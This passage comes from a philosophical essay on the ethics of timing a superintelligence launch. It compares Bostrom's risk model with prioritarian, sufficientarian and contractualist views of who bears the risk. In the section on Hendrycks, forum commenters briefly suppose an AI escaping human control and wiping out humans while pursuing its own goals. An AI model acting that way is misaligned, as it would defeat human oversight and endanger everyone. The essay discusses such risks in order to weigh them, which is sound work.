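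Few people could accept absolute priority for the worst off in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of people with a serious chronic illness. One of them, Darsh, also gets headaches, which makes him slightly worse off than the rest. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everybody else of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill, however many others it would cure. Someone who opposes an exclusive launch because the worst off always come first has to accept this result too. They would do better to give another reason, such as a complaint that each excluded person has in their own right.

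### Would this have blocked ordinary medicine?

Advocates of speed can reply that new treatments have usually reached rich people first. If priority for the worst off is a reason against launching AI, it might seem to be a reason against antiretroviral drugs too.

It isn't, because those drugs, like the COVID-19 vaccines, didn't put anyone who waited for them in extra danger. Every prioritarian view, including leximin, counts a gain for better-off people as an improvement if it makes nobody else worse off. Only those Parfit calls Strong Egalitarians could think such a gain made things worse overall. Prioritarians would have wanted the drugs to reach poor countries much sooner, but they had no reason to wish the drugs had never existed. Masny (2022), in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice*, argues that any plausible principle of distribution, including priority for the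 worse off, requires society both to develop treatments that slow ageing and to distribute them widely.

The reply does succeed against absolute priority, since medicine sometimes puts bystanders in a little danger. Suppose a new drug would give ten more years to the group due to die at 80, but the factory that makes it might leak and kill people in the other group. Under maximin or leximin, a one-in-a-billion chance of a leak would keep the factory closed. If each life is instead valued ex post at minus one over its length in years, the factory could open as long as each person in the other group had less than about an 8% chance of being killed.

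Real drug factories are far safer than that, so moderate priority for the worse off would have let ordinary medicine go ahead. But no regulator would approve a factory with a 5% chance of killing its neighbours, even though the strongest of the three functions would allow it. So something other than moderate priority must protect the neighbours in ordinary life.

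## Does it matter that many people already have enough years?

Even if we give priority to the worst off, centuries of extra life for people who would have reached 80 anyway can outweigh other people's deaths. A critic may answer that someone who reaches 80 already has enough. Sufficientarianism is a theory of justice based on people having enough, and writers on health care have applied a similar idea to length of life.

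### What counts as enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), an essay about money. He argued that morality requires each person to have enough, and that once everyone does, it doesn't matter if some have more than others. For Frankfurt, people have enough money if they are, or could reasonably be, content with what they have. Benbaji points out in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005) that Frankfurt mainly wanted to criticise egalitarianism and never developed his idea into a definite theory of distribution.

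Crisp (2003) went further in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, starting from a problem for prioritarians. Ten people are in serious pain, with well-being of 1, and 15,000 others are doing very well at 98. Someone can either relieve the pain, which raises the ten to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which raises them to 99. Crisp uses a prioritarian scale on which the first point of improvement is worth 100 and the last is worth 1. On this scale, giving the chocolates is better, because they are worth 45,000 in total and the pain relief is worth 37,750.

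In another of his examples, the Beverly Hills case, someone can give fine wine either to rich people at a welfare level of 80 or to even richer people at 90. Crisp sees no reason to favour the merely rich, although they are worse off. He thinks an impartial and compassionate onlooker would feel special concern only for people who are badly off. He therefore gives absolute priority to people below a threshold, except where the benefit is trivial. Among those people, benefits matter more the larger they are, the more people receive them and the worse off those people are. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and he suggests adding up the benefits. His intuition is that "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough" for any being.

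Paula Casal's 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* is the standard criticism. Casal separates a positive thesis, that it matters that people live above some threshold, from a negative thesis, that certain other principles of distribution don't matter. She concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them, as Farrelly (2007) summarises it in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*. Suppose a launch let everyone reach 80 and a few people live to 1,430. On the negative thesis, nobody would have any complaint about how society distributed the extra centuries. Many people who accept the positive thesis would find that hard to believe.

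Later sufficientarians have mostly softened the negative thesis. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, argues that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, but don't disappear. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, defines sufficientarianism as giving benefits below a threshold priority over benefits above it. That priority may be absolute, or it may be a heavier weight that other concerns can sometimes override.

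### Fair innings and the full cup

The best-known version of the idea in bioethics is the "fair innings" argument, which John Harris set out in *The Value of Life* (1985). As Masny describes it, 70 or 80 years are normally enough for a complete life, so when a hospital can't save everyone, it should give priority to patients who have not yet lived that long. The health economist Alan Williams later argued that health services should give extra weight to people who are unlikely to get their fair share of healthy years, such as men in poorer social classes.

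Bostrom considers a related "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad for a person but living much longer is not significantly better, just as a full cup gains nothing from more pouring. He identifies four ways this view affects the best time to launch a superintelligence.

1. A successful launch is worth less, because much of its value was in very long lives. Any improvement in the quality of life still counts.
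2. The young become the worse-off group, since they may not reach 70 and the old already have. Priority for the worse off then favours the young, who can afford to wait.
3. An early launch does more harm to the young, because a failure would stop them from reaching a normal age.
4. The old have little to lose from a failed launch, so the harm falls on the young, which is a further reason to give the interests of the young more weight.

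All four favour waiting, and Bostrom concludes that the best timeline would be significantly longer.

His simple timing model gives a rough size for the first and third effects. Suppose only the years before 70 count for a 30-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% to about 36%. If launch can be delayed, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows only from 9.4 years to about 11.6, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 14.7%. The wait changes little because a 30-year-old who dies of a disease in the meantime still loses decades that count. The other two effects would lengthen the wait further, since people over 70, who have most to gain from haste, hardly matter on the full-cup view.

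### Counting people or counting missing years

A sufficientarian applying a threshold to a risky choice must decide whether to count how many people fall below it or add up how far they fall below it. In the two-group case with a threshold of 70, the two measures give different answers.

Without a launch, half of the people reach 70. After a shared launch, everyone reaches 70 if it succeeds and nobody does if it fails. Judged only by the expected number of people who reach 70, the launch is an improvement if the catastrophe risk is below 50%.

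Suppose we take one person from each group. Without a launch, the person due to die at 80 has no shortfall and the one due to die at 60 falls ten years short. If the launch fails, both die at 30 and fall 40 years short, a total of 80. The launch reduces the expected shortfall only if the risk of failure is below 10/80, or 12.5%. Giving extra weight to the people furthest below the threshold, as Crisp does, lowers this limit further. If the weight grows in proportion to the shortfall, so that each person's shortfall is squared, the limit is about 3%.

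Counting heads allows more risk because it treats a death at 30 as no worse than a death at 60. People in the shorter-lived group already fall below the threshold, so dying sooner doesn't count as a loss. This is a serious fault. Suppose the threshold is 70 and a hospital has one dose of a drug, which would let one patient live to 70 instead of 69 or another live to 60 instead of 30. Counting heads gives the dose to the first patient. Timmer notes that when nobody below the threshold can reach it, some versions imply that we should benefit a person well above it rather than keep a dying patient alive for another minute. Measuring the shortfall avoids both results and is the better guide.

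In the exclusive version, the highest acceptable risk is zero on both measures. Success gives the longer-lived group only years beyond 70, which don't count, and gives the other group nothing, while failure kills everyone 40 years too early.

Partial access also counts for much less than it does when all years count equally. If the shorter-lived group has a 10% chance of getting the treatment, the shortfall measure allows a risk of only 1.4%. A small chance of a very long life can't make up for a large chance of dying young, because most of the extra years count for nothing on this view. Late access, however, does no harm if it arrives in time. People due to die at 60 would still reach 70 if the treatment took 30 years to arrive.

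The limit is zero because the theory gives the extra centuries no weight. If each year after 70 instead counts for a hundredth of an earlier year, which is one way to model the softer versions of the theory, the limit in the exclusive version rises to about 16%, because 1,350 extra years add up even at that rate. If the years after 70 count for nothing, the slightest danger to a 30-year-old rules out such gains, as it does under absolute priority for the worst off. The philosopher Carl Knight criticises the standard version of the theory as excessive in this way because it ignores how large the other benefits are and how many people would get them. He suggests that sufficientarians should weigh having enough against other considerations, which would require them to say how little the extra centuries count.

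### Would the threshold rise?

The results also depend on where the threshold is. For the two-group case, the table gives the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching.

| Age that counts as enough | Shared, counting heads | Shared, measuring shortfall | Exclusive, counting heads | Exclusive, measuring shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 70 | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
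| 80 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | Any below 100% | 43% | Any below 100% | 20% |
| 500 | Any below 100% | 91% | Any below 100% | 84% |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 makes little difference, but raising it past 80 changes the answer, because the longer-lived group then also lacks enough life and its extra years begin to count. An objector who relies on sufficiency therefore needs a threshold that the better-off group already reaches.

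If having enough years means having a normal lifespan, the threshold may rise as people live longer. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, the fair innings would presumably rise to match, because the argument is partly that those who die early miss out on what others get. A threshold based on the full cup doesn't rise with the normal lifespan, because it depends on how much good the years do the person who lives them. Crisp wonders whether his own threshold would look too low in a universe with trillions of far better-off beings, but keeps it at 80 years.

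If the standard for enough years rises with how long people actually live, even a perfectly safe exclusive launch could make things worse on the shortfall measure. Suppose half of the population lived to 1,430 and the standard rose to 500. The other half would go from ten years short to 440 years short, although their lives hadn't changed. Masny argues against tying the standard to actual lifespans, because it is a great tragedy when someone dies at 10 or 20 having achieved very little, even if nobody could have expected that person to live longer. Masny also thinks the usual figure may be too low for many people, because poverty, discrimination and disability leave them without enough time for both a family and work that they value. On that view, some people who reach 80 still lack a complete life, and longer healthy lives would help them too.

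Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes a fixed threshold like Crisp's and a moving one based on fairness relative to other people. This pair fits the AI case quite well. A person who dies at 75 after a good life has enough by the fixed standard, but still has a complaint if a treatment exists and its owners refuse to share it. That complaint is about how the owners behave after the launch, and it doesn't show that the launch made the person's life worse than it would have been.

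### The healthy 75-year-old

Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the things that now come with age, such as illness, pain, loneliness and loss of independence. If those are why a 90th year often seems less attractive than a 30th, the view has little bearing on a world in which AI has restored old people to youthful health, with their friends and family still around them.

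He adds that many old people value more life even as things are. In a 1998 study, Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf consistently underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

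This is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 is worth little to the person living it. It is weaker evidence about the value of living for centuries, since the patients were choosing between months. It also doesn't undermine most sufficientarian theories. Crisp can agree that a healthy 75-year-old would gain enormously from another 50 years, because he counts benefits above the threshold. He only denies that this gain has the same priority as saving someone who would otherwise die at 30. He also cares about old people who are suffering. In one of his cases, a person whose life as a whole has gone very well is dying painfully over several days, and he thinks compassion favours paying for that person's pain relief over a small lifelong benefit for someone much worse off overall.

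A worse problem for the strict full-cup view is that if years after 70 are worth nothing, a failed launch that killed only people over 70 would do no harm by shortening their lives. Almost nobody believes that. At most, then, the idea of having enough years can help in deciding who should get a scarce treatment first, but not in deciding whom others may put in danger, because a healthy 75-year-old has the same objection to being killed as anyone else.

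### Early deaths that people could prevent now

An advocate of speed could accept that early deaths matter most and reply that AI would prevent them. Many of the people who die each day are well under 70. But some of those deaths could be prevented without any new discovery.

The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023, 2.3 million of them in their first month. In rich countries about 5 in every 1,000 children die before age five, compared with 37 worldwide. If every country had matched the rich countries' rate, about four million of those children would have lived. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top-recommended programmes save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. They provide mosquito nets, malaria pills, vitamin A supplements and small payments to parents who get their children vaccinated.

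At $5,000 a life, preventing a million deaths would cost $5 billion. The real cost would be higher, because the cheapest opportunities would run out and many newborns need skilled care that a charity can't simply send to a village. But even $15 billion would be small compared with the more than $300 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together put into capital investment in 2025, much of it for data centres.

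The comparison weakens the case for accepting a risk of extinction to prevent these deaths, because people can prevent many of them without that risk and have chosen not to pay for it. If donors and governments underfund a way of saving a child for $5,000, an AI-designed medicine will also need to be much cheaper or easier to deliver before it reaches the same families. But the comparison doesn't show that anyone should slow AI down. Investors build data centres because they expect a profit, and most of them wouldn't otherwise have paid for mosquito nets. If AI did save children from malaria, that would count in its favour even if nets could have saved them too.

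The argument is stronger for deaths that nobody yet knows how to prevent. The World Health Organization estimates that about 18 million people a year die before 70 from cancer, heart disease and other diseases that don't spread from person to person. Cheap blood pressure pills and less smoking would save many of them, but many cancers have no cure. A sufficientarian can therefore want AI medicine soon for people who would otherwise die of cancer at 50, as long as the launch doesn't put many more people at risk of dying young.

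## Can very large gains for some outweigh deaths among others?

Prioritarians and sufficientarians disagree with Bostrom about how much each year of life counts. Most of them still add up the results for different people, so enough extra centuries of life for some can outweigh early deaths among others, unless their theory gives those centuries no weight. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to add up results across people in this way.

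### The case for adding and the complaint against it

Adding up years of life without regard to whose they are treats everyone alike, because a year counts the same for a billionaire as for a farm worker. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi defended this kind of reasoning by imagining a person choosing between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in them. He argued that a rational chooser would pick the society with the highest average well-being. In the exclusive version of the two-group case, the chooser would have a 50% chance of being in the group that gets the treatment. If only expected years mattered, they would accept a 94% risk that the launch kills everyone.

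Adding up everyone's years also favours sharing, because a successful shared launch gives people about twice as many years on average as a successful exclusive one. Counting years therefore can't justify exclusion itself. The difficulty arises when the only choice is between an exclusive launch and no launch.

John Rawls made the best-known objection to offsetting some people's losses with other people's gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians, who judge acts by total well-being, apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer and another benefit. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick agreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that no social entity makes a sacrifice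 for its own good, because there are only individual people with their own lives. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

The objection that gains for some cannot outweigh deaths among others has little force if everyone shares the benefits of transformative AI. Everyone who risks an early death then also has a chance of living for centuries, as with a patient having risky surgery. If the benefits go only to some, those due to die at 60 bear the risk while others gain, which is the kind of trade Rawls and Nozick objected to.

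Nozick also imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much well-being out of resources that a utilitarian would sacrifice all of humanity to it. Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024) applies the example to AI systems that might one day enjoy far more well-being than people do. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten such systems, each with 100 times the well-being. Replacing the human with them would multiply total well-being by 1,000. A prioritarian who values each individual's well-being at its square root would still count the change as a hundredfold improvement. Hong's remedy is to give priority to worse-off groups as well as worse-off individuals. If two people are equally well off and equally qualified for a job, for example, it may do more good to hire the one from a historically marginalised group. In the two-group case, Hong's view would put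 extra weight on the group due to die at 60.

Other critics of adding up gains and losses across people use rescue cases. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek described a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin, because each of the six would lose only their own life and no one would suffer all five deaths.

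T. M. Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has persuaded more people. Jones, a television station worker, is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt a World Cup match broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do it however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's. His theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he counts only individuals' own reasons as grounds for rejection.

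Each viewer of the match in Scanlon's example stands to lose only a few minutes of football, whereas a person who misses out on a treatment for ageing would lose more than a thousand years of life. The example therefore doesn't show that the excluded group's complaint would win.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live for centuries

In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that the catastrophe risk in his now-or-never calculation could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that the launch kills.

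A LessWrong commenter based an objection on that footnote. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. About 7.8 billion people would die and 240 million would survive. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch, so the launch would be worthwhile by the life-expectancy calculation. The commenter thought almost everyone would find the launch morally reprehensible.

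The commenter then argued that a 97% risk of killing everyone is even worse than the certain deaths of 97% of people. If 3% survived, they could have children and carry on much of what we value, whereas extinction would end all of that. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the certain deaths to the gamble, so if the certain deaths are horrible, the gamble must be too.

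The commenter tried to rule out the obvious replies. A lottery could choose the survivors, in case it seems unfair that some people are safe, and it could choose whole groups of relatives and friends, in case separating families seems cruel. The 3% could also enjoy every other benefit of superintelligence. The commenter argued that someone could then support the gamble only by being purely selfish or by accepting the mass killing as well.

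Bostrom replied by repeating that the calculation doesn't show what risk is acceptable and pointing to his later, fuller models. He added that people may have reasons to regard "going out and killing some random subset" of humanity differently from letting technology progress, even if the results were exactly parallel. He also said that a lottery would give everyone equal chances but lead to radically unequal outcomes, and that some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes.

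The commenter accepted the clarification of "acceptable" and admitted overlooking inequality of outcomes, but thought the objection still held. The objection also applies to the later models, with a smaller percentage. For example, if the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's timing formula recommends launching when it reaches 32%. Under the formula, this launch is exactly as good as one certain to kill 32% of the people alive at the time. The commenter compared choosing the best date for such a launch to choosing the best time "to enact horror".

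The commenter is right that the calculation leaves out something most people care about. If it rates a shared gamble as equal to a mass killing, it can't determine what anyone is permitted to do. Bostrom concedes this, and he told other readers that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people's interests as his overall view, though he thinks it could be part of a more plausible one.

The stronger claim, that accepting the gamble commits someone to accepting the killing, doesn't follow. If the killing is horrible because most people die so that a few others can gain, that objection doesn't apply to a shared gamble, in which everyone lives or dies together and nobody dies to give someone else centuries of life. The gamble may still be worse than the killing for future generations.

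The lottery makes the comparison harder for Bostrom. Before the launch, each person would have the same 3% chance of a very long life in both cases. Bostrom's reply about unequal outcomes distinguishes the two cases only for people who object to inequality itself. A prioritarian who values each length of life and adds up the results gets the same total for both. His remark about going out and killing people counts against a lottery followed by executions, but not against the case in his footnote, where the launch itself kills 97% of people at random.

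Part of the horror may also come from the odds. Few people would accept a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying today, even if nobody else were involved. Bostrom's fuller assumptions, including discounting and risk aversion, lower the highest acceptable chance of death to 61%. A launch certain to kill 61% of people would still seem monstrous, so the odds can explain only part of the horror.

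The commenter also suggested waiting a few decades until the risk was close to zero. If the risk fell by 5% a year, it would still be about 6% after 40 years. In Bostrom's model, 63% of the people now alive would have died by then, though nobody would have imposed those deaths through an early launch.

The commenter's argument is much stronger against an exclusive launch. In that gamble, people who can't gain anything face death so that others can live for centuries, which is also what makes the mass killing repellent. Bostrom's best reply to the commenter, that everyone takes the risk for their own sake, is false for the excluded group.

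### When only comparable claims add up

Unlike Taurek, most people want to save five lives rather than one, but they also want to rescue Jones, however many people are watching the match. Limited aggregation is an attempt to accommodate both judgments. Frances Kamm, who did much to develop the idea in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), gives the example of a doctor who can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives, and that the two people in danger of death should have equal chances.

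Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) proposes that a smaller claim should count against a stranger's larger one only if the person who has it could permissibly put it first. By this test, no number of headaches can outweigh a death, but enough people losing their legs might, because a person may be allowed to save their own legs rather than a stranger's life.

This test protects the excluded group fairly well. A 30-year-old who would otherwise live to 60 may surely refuse to die so that a stranger can reach 1,430, even though the stranger would gain 45 times as many years as the 30-year-old would lose. The 30-year-old's claim therefore counts, as do those of everyone in the same position. The answer is less clear if the risk is tiny, since most people would probably think it wrong to refuse a one-in-a-million risk of death that would give someone else an extra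 thousand years. But nobody would have to accept a 5% or 10% risk for a stranger. Voorhoeve's test could therefore leave out the excluded group's claims at LeCun's estimate, below one in 10,000, but could hardly do so at the median estimate among AI researchers.

### The largest claim can belong to the winners

Scanlon's method of comparing single complaints can work against the excluded group in the two-group case, even though it stops a large total from outweighing one person's complaint.

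Suppose only 1% of the population would get the treatment, and these people would reach 80 without it. The other 99% would die at 60 and gain nothing from a successful launch. If the launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, each excluded person loses 15 expected years when it goes ahead. Each recipient loses 650 expected years when it is cancelled. The 99 excluded people for each recipient would together lose 1,485 years, so adding up the years rules out the launch. Comparing the largest individual loss on each side, 650 years against 15, favours it.

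With x as the catastrophe risk, adding up the years favours a launch as long as

99 × 30 × x < 1,400 × (1 − x) − 50

which is true below about 31%. The rule that compares only the largest expected losses drops the 99 and allows any risk up to about 94%. If the two groups stay the same size, and 1% of all people get the treatment, all of them from the longer-lived half, the limits are 25% and 93%.

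If the treatment went to only one person out of eight billion, the 94% limit would stay the same, whereas adding up everyone's years would forbid any risk above about one in 180 million. Refusing to add protects Jones because he has the most at stake, but in an exclusive launch it favors the people who expect to live for 1,400 years, who then have the most at stake.

A contractualist has two main ways to avoid this result. One is to say that very large gains don't create proportionally large claims. A doctor with a single dose of a drug would find it hard to tell a patient who could gain 30 years from it that their claim was negligible because someone else could gain 1,350. So perhaps no gain should count as more than 50 years, which is the most that anybody in the example would lose by dying at 30.

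The table shows the highest acceptable risk when 1% of people get the treatment, with and without this cap. In the last row, a person's expected loss counts only if it is at least a tenth of the largest loss on the other side. This one-tenth threshold is arbitrary and stricter than Voorhoeve's test.

| How to compare claims | Every year counts | No gain counts for more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|
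| Add up everyone's years | 31% | 1.6% |
| Compare only the largest loss on each side | 94% | 38% |
| Add up only comparable losses | 79% | 12.5% |

A rule that caps gains but doesn't add gains and losses across people still allows a 38% chance of killing everybody to benefit one person in a hundred. Of the six limits on risk, only the 1.6% limit is below 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers. People who object to an exclusive launch therefore have good reason to keep adding, because so many people are in danger. Their case is weakened by giving full weight to every extra century.

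A cap would also lower the limit in the shared version from 97% to about 56%, because most of what everybody would gain would no longer count. An objector who adopts a cap is therefore also arguing against a launch that benefits everyone.

The other way to avoid this conclusion is to count harms more heavily than missed benefits. If each year a failed launch takes away counted ten times as much as a year someone never gains, the limit under the largest-loss rule would drop only from 94% to 63%. Counting lost years a hundred times as much would lower it to 14%. Many people think killing is much worse than failing to extend a life. But those who think no benefit to others could justify the risk are no longer weighing claims against each other.

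These limits matter because some people inside the companies think the risk is high. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios adds that he wrote this weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. A 10% risk from an exclusive launch would fall within five of the six limits in the table.

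### Prospects or outcomes?

Contractualists also disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before a risky act or their fates afterwards. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children if nobody acts. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The risks are independent, so about 1,000 children would almost certainly die.

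Each child might reasonably prefer the second vaccine, so an ex ante contractualist like Frick can justify it to every one of them. An ex post contractualist looks at the 1,000 children who will die so that others can keep the use of a leg. On that view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

The same reasoning might seem to justify killing a few people, chosen by lottery, in medical experiments if this improved everyone's prospects. Frick avoids this conclusion by requiring each step of a plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time, so the people chosen can object to being killed once the lottery is over. This supports Bostrom's distinction between a technology that might kill people and a lottery followed by killing. But a launch that itself killed 97% of people at random would pass Frick's test, since nobody could know beforehand who would die.

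When a launch would kill either everyone or no one, the two approaches give the danger the same weight, because an excluded person's chance of dying equals the chance that anybody dies. The approaches can still differ on the gains, and when they do, what people know matters a great deal.

Suppose everyone has 40 years left and 1% of people will get the treatment. If nobody can tell who they are, each person has a 1% chance, and an ex ante contractualist would use the corresponding 25% limit. If someone then published a list of the people who would get the treatment, those on the list would have the largest expected loss from cancelling the launch, and the limit would jump to 94%. But the number of people who would gain and the number who might die would be the same as before.

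An ex post contractualist who compares only the largest losses avoids the jump, but gets 94% with or without the list, since somebody will live for centuries either way. Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) argues more generally that minimising the strongest complaint leads to implausible results in some risky cases, whether one looks at prospects or outcomes. The AI example supports this, though a contractualist can soften the result by capping very large gains.

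### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, extends the worry about adding up well-being beyond people now alive. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Such a person resembles someone who would feed humanity to Nozick's utility monster.

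This argument differs from Bostrom's, whose calculations count only people alive now and give no value to happy AIs. By his figures, replacing humanity with AIs would be a total loss. The two arguments are alike only in adding up value across separate lives, so refuting one would not necessarily refute the other.

*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended Hendrycks's essay as well informed, although the poster didn't agree with his conclusions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members are sympathetic to utilitarianism. One reply objected that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about extinction, and that a utilitarian can have good reasons to keep humans in control because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. It also complained that Hendrycks assumes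 impartial utilitarianism must be wrong because it can lead to a conclusion he dislikes, when it would also have led to conclusions that slave owners disliked.

Another reply said that even someone who wanted a flourishing AI civilisation would need to make AI pursue the right goals. An AI that escaped human control would follow whatever goals it happened to have, and those might have nothing to do with anyone's well-being. A further comment answered that an AI told to maximise its own well-being might succeed and wipe out humans along the way. The first point gives utilitarians a good reason to be cautious about launching early, but no reason to protect people once the AI is reliable.

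Hendrycks has proposed eigenism as an alternative to impartial adding. It holds that people should care about others in proportion to how similar those others are to them, with less weight on near-copies. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, an online essay, calculates from his illustrative figures that a person would matter to themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger would. A commenter on the forum pointed out that the theory's table gives a family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

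Hendrycks describes the figures as illustrative, but the theory would do little to protect people left out of an exclusive launch. A developer who followed it would give little weight to the deaths of people in distant countries or to whether the medicine ever reached them.

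## How should the claims of the old, the young and the unborn be weighed?

Even if everyone were sure of getting the treatment, people would disagree about when to launch, because not everyone can wait for a safer system. Bostrom expects old and sick people to want an earlier date than young and healthy ones, but he doesn't work out how much earlier. His timing formula gives an answer if we replace the average death rate with each person's own. The table uses the familiar example, in which the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year.

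| Years a person expects to live without AI | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 50% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

Anyone with less than about nine years left to live would do best with a launch today. A person with two years left would want an immediate launch at any risk up to 82%.

The formula's constant death rate is roughly right for someone with an advanced cancer but badly wrong for the young. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country expects about 60 more years but has only about a one-in-1,400 chance of dying in the next one. Bostrom assumes the same death rate after a successful launch, so the 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting another year. With typical rich-country death rates, they would do best to wait about 30 years, until middle age had raised their chance of dying and the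 launch risk had dropped to about 2%. An 80-year-old who expects ten more years has about a 5% chance of dying this year, not the 10% the formula assumes, and would do best to wait about three years instead of four months. Real death rates therefore lengthen the best wait for both, and widen the gap between them from 12 years to more than 25.

### The dying and the young

People with little time left have reason to object to delay. If the launch came after 12.7 years, the best date for someone expected to live another 60 years, only 28% of people expected to live another ten years would survive to see it. In the simple model, the older group's life expectancy would be 348 years, compared with 701 at their own best date. Someone with 60 years left can expect 996 years at their own best date and 720 if the launch comes after four months. The young therefore lose slightly less from the early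 launch (276 years) than the old lose from the late one (353 years).

A failed launch takes from both people the same chance of living for 1,400 years. On Bostrom's figures, that chance is worth far more than the ordinary years they would lose, which are 60 for the young person and ten for the old one. Haste mainly deprives the young person of a safer chance later, which the old person never had. The young person's claim grows stronger if the extra centuries count for little. A launch at 48% risk takes an average of 29 ordinary years from the young person and five from the old one, so someone who thinks 70 or 80 years are enough will side with the young.

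People usually tolerate rules that favour one age group, such as free bus travel for pensioners, because everyone expects to be old one day. Sá Valente discusses the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure's version of this argument and objects that not everyone lives to be old. About one in five deaths in Europe from 2015 to 2020 were of people aged 15 to 65. The argument fits the launch of transformative AI even less well, because the launch happens only once. Today's 80-year-olds had no chance of a cure for ageing when they were 20, and they will never have one if the launch comes too late for them.

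Sá Valente takes another approach from Ronald Dworkin, asking what insurance people would buy if they didn't know how long they would live. Suppose half the population has ten years left and half has 60, and someone must choose a launch date without knowing which half they are in. If they care only about their expected years, they will launch after about 4.2 years, at a risk of 32%. A more cautious person would probably wait longer.

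Bostrom points out that people also care about each other, so an old person might accept some delay for a grandchild's sake and a young person some haste for a parent's. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. In the example, a grandmother with ten years left and a grandson with 60 who valued each other's years as much as their own would both choose to wait 4.2 years. Bostrom adds that if the old get extra weight because they are worse off, the people they love get some extra weight too. Since those people are mostly younger, this favours waiting a little longer.

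He offers no evidence that the two kinds of love are equally strong. Many parents would give up their own remaining years to protect a child, and few would want the child to run a greater risk of death for their sake. If so, family feeling is a reason, perhaps a substantial one, to go slower.

### Would anyone ever launch?

The dying rarely decide when a technology is ready, so Bostrom worries that successive groups of healthy decision-makers might each find reasons to wait. The launch may then never happen, even if each group is consistent.

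Because the risk falls over time, Bostrom's basic model doesn't postpone the launch forever, which one LessWrong reader feared it would do, but births do cause a problem. Death rates among people alive today will rise as they age, which brings their best launch date closer. By that date, though, hundreds of millions of others will have been born, and a planner who counts everyone alive then will have more reason to wait because these people are younger.

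If births kept the world's death rate at today's level, a planner who always went by that rate would still launch after a delay of about 20 years.

A committee of healthy 40-year-olds would wait longer. If each member had a 0.2% chance of dying in any year, and younger people replaced them as they aged, the committee would launch after about 35 years, at a risk of 1.2%. A committee whose members were always 20 would never launch, because their death rate would already be as low as the treatment could make it. Of the people who might make the decision today, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are in their early forties, while Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73.

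Bostrom thinks competition between several developers would probably prevent endless delay. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Moving at an agreed pace therefore risks endless delay in a way that a race doesn't. An agreement could make such delay less likely by setting in advance the level of risk at which the launch would go ahead, since that would leave each new group less room to invent reasons for waiting.

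### The argument from astronomical waste

All these calculations leave out people who may be born after the launch. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* counts everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that about 100 trillion potential lives are lost for every second we delay settling them. Taken alone, that seems an overwhelming reason to hurry.

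Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what people could do with them, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

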